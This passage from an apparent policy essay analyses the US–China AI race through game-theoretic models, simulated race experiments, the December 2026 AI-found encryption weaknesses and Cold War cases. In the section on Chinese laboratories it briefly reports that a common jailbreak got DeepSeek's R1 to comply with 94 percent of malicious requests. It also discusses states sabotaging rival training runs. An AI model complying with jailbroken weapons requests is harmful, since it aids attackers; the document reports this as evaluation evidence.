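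There are two reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but an AI agent can often use the software a company already has and do some of the work of installing itself. Some military uses don't depend on wide adoption. A small team with a data centre could break codes or attack networks even if few companies had adopted AI. Ding's history is therefore better evidence against lasting economic dominance than against a sudden military surprise.

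Theft can also erode a lead. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's most advanced technology to develop Kimi K3, Phoenix Television reported. In September American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of stealing trade secrets on an "industrial scale". Both times, China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Its spokeswoman asked Washington to stop making false accusations, according to Legal Daily, a newspaper for China's legal system.

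If the accusations are true, they weaken the American case as well as China's reputation, because a lead will not last if models can be copied this easily. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a December Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI are still vulnerable to state hackers. In the table, stealing the best American model in month 8 would immediately take China from 0 to 80. But China would still need chips to run it, and the United States could run many more copies for the next round of research. Theft therefore erodes a lead in models more than a lead in compute.

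### Attack, defence and a model that does both

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Whether AI favours attack depends on the kind of war. A state that can hide its nuclear weapons can protect itself, so if Fearon is right about deterrents, defence keeps the advantage in nuclear war, where it matters most. He guesses that AI will help defenders on land too, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors could detect them.

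He is less sure about cyberattack. If both sides may have hackers hidden in each other's networks, neither can trust its own systems to work, and both may hesitate to start a war. But one side might learn to clear its own networks and disable the other's command systems at the same time. Until the other side recovered, the attacker could win a conventional war quickly.

AI does much worse on Jervis's other variable, how easily states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The same model can design a drug, run a warehouse and find flaws in a bank's software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, give the example of drones that monitor crops but could, with small changes, find or strike targets. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers and look like any other. To learn what a model is for, inspectors might need its code, its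 training data and details of how its owner uses it, all of which may be commercial or military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe write about the line between civilian and military AI. Jervis's line, between defense and offense, is even harder to see, because an openly military model can serve both purposes at once. If the model finds a flaw in a common operating system, an army can repair its own computers or break into someone else's. Its commanders can honestly call the model a defensive tool and still have the means to attack.

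In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments have to guess how far their rivals have got. She thinks faster and more open progress could therefore make the world safer. But companies and governments have the most reason to keep the most powerful discoveries secret, as happened with encryption at the end of 2026.

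### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Websites, banks and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics. Before the announcement, the companies had told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not say which encryption methods had weaknesses or how the models had found them. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies described them as no immediate threat to the public.

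Washington had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the companies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Reuters then reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped sensitive research of this kind, and that the NSA might require companies to report any breakthrough.

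A Chinese analyst could learn from this that at least two American companies have unreleased models that can make new discoveries in cryptography. The analyst could also learn that the US government hears about such discoveries before anyone else and helps decide when others are told. Both companies evidently take the danger seriously, since they plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, several years early.

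The analyst could not learn which systems were at risk, how much compute an attack would take or whether the NSA had already tried one. No one in Beijing could verify that the research had stopped, since the US government could continue it in secret.

The announcement is also some evidence of restraint. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum encryption at once, and China could read the warning too. A government that wanted only to spy would have kept quiet and let its rivals keep using weak encryption. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments. It warned that attackers are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and a Chinese official would assume that the NSA does the same. Switching encryption would protect China's future messages, but not any messages the NSA has already stored.

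A lead in AI could bring this advantage, but a rival could largely remove it within a few years. It need not threaten China's nuclear deterrent. Fearon suggests adding paper tables of random codes to the ordinary encryption used to communicate with nuclear forces. If each code is truly random and used only once, no mathematical discovery can break it.

The early Chinese coverage was attentive but not alarmed. On 3 December Cailian Press, a financial news service, reported Washington's assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Four days later Hu Dingkun, a reporter for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, looked for hidden meaning in the American statements of 2 December. They referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, so he concluded that more than one company had found more than one weakness. He also concluded that these went beyond a theoretical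 attack, published by Anthropic on 30 November, on some post-quantum methods. By then the companies had confirmed much of this. Hu did not accuse Washington of seeking dominance, and he quoted the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell, who thought that nobody could exploit the weakness yet.

These articles show how closely Chinese journalists read American announcements, but they are poor evidence of what leaders think. In September, after American executives called for slower development, a foreign ministry spokesman had already said that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves, according to Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet. The same objection applies to a process in which two American companies and their government decide when to tell the rest of the world about a danger.

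Cooperation between the laboratories and the government can reassure Americans but look in Beijing like a state gaining private access to its companies' most dangerous discoveries. Segal, in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, calls the coordination a positive sign and hopes to see more of it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised it in a statement that also promised to ensure "America's leadership in these emerging and consequential technologies".

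China also has some ability to find encryption flaws with AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese competition to develop new security standards. In two months of testing, researchers in Finland and China listed 556 problems with the 119 proposals. Chinese models helped find 63 of these problems, including 25 critical ones, and a model from Z.ai helped find 56 of the 63. But these were flaws in drafts, which are easier to find than flaws in methods that experts have attacked for decades.

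The competition also shows that China has not yet chosen a replacement of its own. It could adopt the American-backed standards, which are public, but it has some reason to distrust them. In 2014 the American standards agency withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened it.

### Why a leader's promise is hard to believe

Even a sincere American promise never to exploit a decisive advantage might fail, for reasons Fearon explained in an earlier article, "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually some settlement they would both prefer. But a side that will soon be much stronger cannot bind itself to honour the settlement once it has gained that strength. The weaker side may therefore fight while it still can.

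In this example, two states divide influence worth 100, and the weaker one now has 40. If the leader gained a monopoly on superintelligence, it could leave the weaker state with 5. The weaker state can prevent this by sabotaging the leader's project now, but each side would lose 10.

| Outcome | Leader | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins and keeps its promise | 60 | 40 |
| The weaker state sabotages the project | 50 | 30 |
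| The leader wins and breaks its promise | 95 | 5 |

Both states would rather have a promise that the leader keeps than sabotage by the weaker state. But once the leader has won, it can gain another 35 by breaking its promise, and nobody can stop it. If the weaker state thinks the chance that the leader will keep its promise is *q*, trusting the leader is worth 5 + 35*q*. Sabotage is worth 30, so trust is better only if *q* is above 71 percent. A weaker state that is 60 percent sure the leader will keep its promise will therefore choose sabotage, even though a kept promise would leave both states better off.

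The example so far assumes that a monopoly is certain and that sabotage always works. Let *x* be the chance that the leader gains a monopoly and abuses it, and *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this. Sabotage then reduces the weaker state's expected loss by 35 × *x* × *s* but itself causes a loss of 10, so it is worthwhile only if *x* × *s* is above 29 percent. If Chinese leaders thought there was only a one-in-five chance of an American monopoly, they would do better to wait, even if they expected Washington to break every promise. Doubts about lasting dominance therefore make the commitment problem much less dangerous, provided that Chinese leaders share them.

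Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that these bargains fail because of large and rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make a series of small concessions, and the other state can still react if the concessions stop. The slow adoption that Ding expects would leave room for such bargaining, but seven years' progress in eight months would not.

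A leading state that wanted China to believe its promises could hand over something now that it could not take back. In the example, a gift worth 25 would be enough, because the weaker state would then have 30 even if the leading state later broke its word. A trained model is one such gift, since nobody can recall it once another country has a copy. The share of future benefits that Amodei and Aschenbrenner propose is much less reassuring, because the winner could stop sharing them. Any gift large enough to reassure China would also reduce the American lead.

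The leader could also remain open to punishment, for example by not building systems to hunt Chinese missile submarines. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND considers whether the United States could deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. He thinks this would be difficult, since several private companies own them and many of the centres could replace one another. He finds rewards more credible when they continue for as long as both sides behave well. He also warns that a rival will pay more attention to actions than to words, so promises of restraint will achieve little if the leader is visibly racing.

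### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could secretly spoil its rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. It would have reason to do so whether it expected the project to succeed or expected its owners to lose control of the AI. Since every government knows this, none would dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough for this balance to exist already. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centres away from cities and let one another see some of what happens inside them.

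The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but an attempt to build superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial work until very late. A country threatening sabotage has to decide when a rival has gone too far, and Mueller expects outsiders to find progress hard to follow. China could start a crisis over an ordinary commercial product, or act only after its threat had failed to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

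An attacker may also struggle to do enough damage, because the American AI industry is spread over many companies and sites, and developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. If sabotage had only an even chance of preventing a monopoly in the example, *x* would have to be above 57 percent to make it worthwhile. But an attacker can choose the weakest point, and a secret operation may cost very little. Mueller adds that retaliation against Chinese data centres might not deter China if it were losing, because it could gain from an exchange in which both sides lost their best projects.

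Open military attack is less likely. The path from an AI race to war that most concerns Mueller is preventive attack, which means striking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American leaders seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The US did not do it, however, and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the risk of retaliation raised the cost of acting from 10 to 30 in the example, even an attack certain to succeed would make sense only if *x* was above 86 percent. Mueller stresses that deterrence usually works between great powers because the damage from war is so obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks that escalate.

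China might also not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect. This strategy fits China's current emphasis on adoption, but it would lose its appeal if Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner could shut them out permanently.

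A state that already had AGI might also attack its rivals to stop them from getting it. Mueller makes this point, citing *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Fearon's doubts apply here too, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. But the possibility of such an attack gives Chinese leaders another reason to fear falling behind, even if they have no plans to attack anyone.

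Desperate governments sometimes take risks that look foolish from outside, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders becoming that desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. Their decision would depend more on what they believed about AI than on what it could do, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's power to coerce others while its rival is insecure. He admits that Washington has little influence over this compared with companies that promise as much as possible to attract investors. In the example, if sabotage were sure to work, talk of "complete dominance" that raised China's estimate of *x* from 20 to 40 percent would lead it to strike instead of wait.

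## Whether fear of losing makes development less safe

Even if it never attacks anyone, a government that fears permanent defeat could let its developers take more risks. Anthropic argues that an American lead reduces this danger, because a developer who is well ahead has time to be careful. Critics of racing reply that pursuing a lead frightens the rival into taking risks. One of the earliest models of an AI race includes both effects, so we can use it to work out when each is stronger.

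### A race in which caution costs speed

The model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that later appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Four things determine how dangerous the race is:

- *Capability* is a team's ability to build AI.
- *Safety* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
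- The *number of teams* affects how hard each has to compete.
- *Enmity* is how bad each team finds a rival's victory. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is the enmity. Overtaking therefore pays only if

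*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result and explain that, at that level, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

### Lead against enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.3, or 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), so the follower gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

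Now suppose the leading country declares that it wants dominance and invests more to get it. Its lead grows to 0.3, but its rival becomes more afraid and enmity rises to 0.8. Safety falls to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 percent.

| Leader's safety | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead 0.2** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Lead 0.3** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Advocates of a lead are right that a bigger lead makes the race safer, and their critics are right that more enmity makes it more dangerous, if the other factor stays the same. When both grow, safety falls if enmity grows by the larger proportion. In the example, the lead grew by half while enmity doubled, so safety fell. A lead of 0.4 would have kept safety at 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 would have made the leader completely safe despite the hostility. The model's best support for the American case is that a large enough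 lead makes up for any amount of enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this two-team case only the follower's enmity affects the result, because the follower decides whether to gamble. While the United States is ahead, how careful the American team can be without risking its lead depends on how much China fears an American victory, and American fear of a Chinese victory makes no difference. Washington would then have a selfish reason to reassure Beijing, even if it had no wish to slow down.

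Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or convert a lead of nine months into a number like 0.2, so the model cannot show which effect is stronger in reality. It also treats the lead and the enmity as separate, although one policy can change both. Chip controls, for example, widen the American lead and are also what Chinese scholars most often cite as proof of American hostility.

The model also assumes that each team decides only once, so nobody can respond later, steal a rival's work, sabotage it or agree to inspections. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Enmity is capped at 1, so no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some governments might. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to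 avoid falling behind, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied.

For the American case, the most important simplification is treating each country as a single team. The lead that matters is the one over the closest rival, which may well be in the same country. An American company two years ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another American company would still have to hurry, unless it minded losing to the other American company much less than losing to China.

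### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

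Ignorance is safest because teams have less reason to cut corners when they cannot tell whether they are weak or nearly level with a rival. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises to between 60 and 72 percent, depending on what the teams know. The risk falls when skill matters more than haste. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, a team gains relatively less by cutting corners, and two teams with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other face a 42 percent risk instead of 67 percent.

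Jeffrey Ding cites this paper in ChinAI to support his doubt that a large American lead would be safer. The passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that took chances is then less likely to win. The paper's result on leads counts against his view. His stronger point is that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which would be especially harmful if governments later wanted to verify agreements through the chips themselves.

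The advantage of ignorance may disappear in a longer contest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while knowledge of AI safety advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

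Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking an understanding to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. That rivalry resembles a long contest more than a single decision, at least until one side makes a breakthrough that the other cannot respond to.

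However, a country that wanted to keep a lead of 12 to 24 months might have to give up part of it to exercise restraint. In the restrained outcome that they construct, the leader stops at some distance beyond what safety knowledge can support, but the follower keeps racing until it catches up.

### When states would choose restraint

Two later models describe when a government would hold back out of self-interest. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to go faster and give less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one country speeds up, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either speeds up, both suffer harm *c* from dangers such as misuse, war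 or loss of control.

A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 6 and *x* is one quarter. A country that speeds up alone then gains 1. If the shared harm is 1.5, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Now suppose the technology and its dangers stay the same, but Chinese leaders become convinced that the winner would dominate the loser, so they value second place at only 2. Speeding up alone now gains China 2, which is more than the shared harm, so it races. The United States then races too, even if its own values are the same, because in this model a country always does better to speed up once its rival has.

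Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits its assumption that the shared danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. The American response depends on that assumption, because if a second racer added to the danger, the United States might do better to let China race alone.

In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each one, and until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady development pays well in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to speed up permanently if the other speeds up, provided it can detect cheating. If both sides share Amodei's belief that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest, cooperation is harder because they have little time left to benefit from it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial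 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later set of RAND games, also finds that risks which accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can start ahead, and examines when each would pause work on superintelligence. A state that pauses faces no risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that races accepts a 15 percent risk, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth less, down to nothing if the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning, which the older model did not allow.

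The table applies their formulas to a case where a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as a safe victory is good. The first column shows the stronger state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Stronger state's chance of winning | Value of a safe defeat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 88% | 0 | The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races |
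| 88% | 0.3 | Both pause |

A lead makes the stronger state more careful and the weaker one more reckless. Between equally matched states, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. When the stronger state has an 88 percent chance of winning, the weaker one will pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad, because it will very likely lose if both pause. If it races while the stronger state pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, lower than the 15 percent when both race but higher than when both pause.

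In the last row, the loser keeps something of value and both states pause. Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope for something close to this when they propose that a winning coalition share AI's benefits, but the commitment problem is an obstacle.

The two states' confidence that superintelligence is possible also matters. If they are less sure of it and evenly matched, they will agree to pause when a catastrophe is only about 0.8 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards restraint, because experts, the public and officials have become more worried about losing control of AI since 2023. But their evidence is mostly American opinion polls, open letters and the new AI safety institutes, which reveal little about Chinese leaders. The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion is more direct evidence, but still slight.

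### How people behave in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into paired races. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

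The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

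The experiment had no group that worked without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself makes people careless. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. But players' responses to an opponent's last move fit the claim that racing by one side prompts the other to race, and they appeared even though no ideology or national interest was at stake.

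*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer game called Intelligence Rising, which facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams played two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort without knowing what the others would do. Teams could also keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. Most sessions had eight to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

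The company teams often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Agreements to slow down suffered from distrust and deception, but good outcomes almost always required coordination. Over the years the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

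These games, played before DeepSeek's breakthrough and the American push for dominance in 2025, show how informed people expected a race to go. They are weak evidence of how governments would act. The findings are the reflections of three facilitators, who designed the game and decided the results of players' actions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game also put players in a race from the start, so it could not test whether they would have begun one.

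### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to real companies. It thinks a close race would push American and Chinese developers to release models faster without proper precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate them. As evidence that Chinese practice is already weaker, it says that only three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

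CAISI also tested a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models did.

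The gap in these tests is large, but the figures cannot show that competition caused it, because they compare two countries rather than a close race and a relaxed one. Much of the gap must have another cause, since American laboratories compete fiercely with one another and have Chinese rivals only months behind, yet their models refused far more of the malicious requests.

Fear of losing could still be part of the explanation. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams generally take fewer precautions than stronger ones. A laboratory that is behind and short of chips has good reason to use them for catching up instead of safety tests. But it would have the same reason if its only fear were losing customers to another Chinese company.

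Other causes are just as plausible. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so developers have less reason to build good ones. Chinese officials often put political stability first, which may lead companies to concentrate their safeguards on political content instead of biological weapons. Anthropic itself reports that more researchers in Chinese laboratories are becoming concerned about safety, but that practices have not caught up. That lag seems at least as likely to come from the field being young as from a decision to take risks.

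Researchers could learn more by following the same laboratories over time. If a Chinese company tested its models less whenever the American lead grew, fear of falling behind would be a good explanation. If trailing companies in Europe and the United States also skipped tests, the cause would be their market position rather than fear of American dominance.

If being behind does make developers careless, a policy of keeping China behind makes Chinese AI less safe. A Chinese system can trail the best American one by months and still help someone make a weapon, and once its weights are public nobody can withdraw it. The racing model leaves out this risk because it assumes that only the winner's safety matters.

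### American rules and American rivals

American officials and companies also cite China when they oppose safeguards. The AI Action Plan promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who argue against regulation because America might fall behind its competitors. Companies made a similar argument against California's safety bill in 2024.

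This fits Anthropic's prediction that governments in a close race will hesitate to regulate, except that the administration argued this way while it believed the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that "we are leading China, and all others", and add that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. Aschenbrenner expected a leader to use part of its lead to work on safety. A leader can also take its lead as proof that its methods work, or want a larger lead.

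Not every loss of safety capacity comes from fear of China. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, targeted all federal employees who were still on probation. Rendall and colleagues note that this hit most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. The cuts cannot have been meant to help the US beat China, since they involved dismissing the government's own AI specialists.

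Rivalry between American companies may matter more to safety than either government does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, with no foreign rival. Each gains by arriving early but bears only part of the danger its haste creates. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

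These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, and set the strength of commercial competition so that the laboratories would choose to race that fast. But the model shows that a national lead need not give anyone time to be careful, because the United States could be years ahead of China while its own companies still raced one another.

In the same model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Safety research without a speed limit is also a poor substitute, since the risk would still be 54 percent if every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for it. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop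 AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

That month Amodei also called for slower development at the frontier, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. These executives still cared about the danger despite competing, but their support did not lead them to slow down alone, apart from Anthropic's short delay in training its next model, which a later section discusses. If China were the main reason for their reluctance, a bigger American lead should make them more willing to slow down. If they mainly fear one another, a rule that binds all the American companies would do more for safety than several extra months' lead over China.

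## What Cold War cases show about fear of permanent inferiority

Several times between 1939 and 1991, governments feared that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. These fears were real, unlike those in models and games, which researchers choose in advance, and historians can now compare them with the rival's own records. If the spiral model is right, the frightened government should have sped up its weapons program because of what it saw or heard about its rival. If it would have built the same weapons anyway, its ambitions explain more than its fear does. The evidence from these cases is mixed.

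### The race against a German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia, and a Nazi monopoly on the weapon could have decided the war.

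But Germany was not racing. Early in 1942, its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed most of the research to a civilian council. Months later, the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. The Germans did not speed up in response to American progress either, because they did not know about it and thought they were ahead. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

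In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, the only scientist known to have done so. The others carried on, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. One reason to continue was the war with Japan, and another was the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, later testified that he had regarded the Soviets as the enemy almost from the start. President Truman had only recently taken office and relied heavily on his senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's history of the decision to use the bomb.

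Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began but not why it continued. By the time that fear had gone, the project had factories, a large workforce and new purposes. Proof that China is not racing to superintelligence might likewise have little effect on American AI companies.

### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

Soviet spies began gathering information on the bomb in 1941. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin's government authorised atomic research in September 1942 but kept it small, because it could not spend heavily on an uncertain weapon while fighting Germany. In December 1944 Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria for an all-out effort to build the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first four years later.

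The historian David Holloway told American Experience that Stalin and the leadership saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. The United States did have a nuclear monopoly, although it still had only nine bombs in 1946. A Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* stresses that Stalin and Beria had not acted on their own spies' warnings. Years of secret reports had led only to a modest Soviet bomb programme, which became huge after the destruction of Hiroshima.

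By August 1945, Germany's defeat had also freed money and people, and Soviet teams had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Stalin had already approved research on a bomb, so he would probably have built one in any case. Hiroshima does more to explain his hurry than his decision to build it, and that hurry harmed people. From 1949 the plutonium plant in the Urals discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied drinking water to villages downstream. American plants polluted too, but of these cases, the Soviet bomb comes closest to what critics of the American case for an AI lead fear, which is that a frightened rival will speed up and take more risks.

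### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Americans began to fear a "missile gap" that would let Moscow destroy their bombers on the ground. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union could have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, compared with 130 for the United States.

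The secret forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table compares the intelligence agencies' 1959 estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers with what they believed once they had better evidence. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the 1959 estimate as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

| Mid-year | Main forecast, 1959 | Air Force forecast, 1959 | Later estimate |
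|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 |
| 1964 | At least 350 | 880 | 205–235 |

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, from September 1961, gives the first two of the later figures, and its figure for 1963 was a forecast. The last figure comes from a 1964 estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian. According to Military Wiki, the true number in 1961 was four, so even 10 to 25 was too high.

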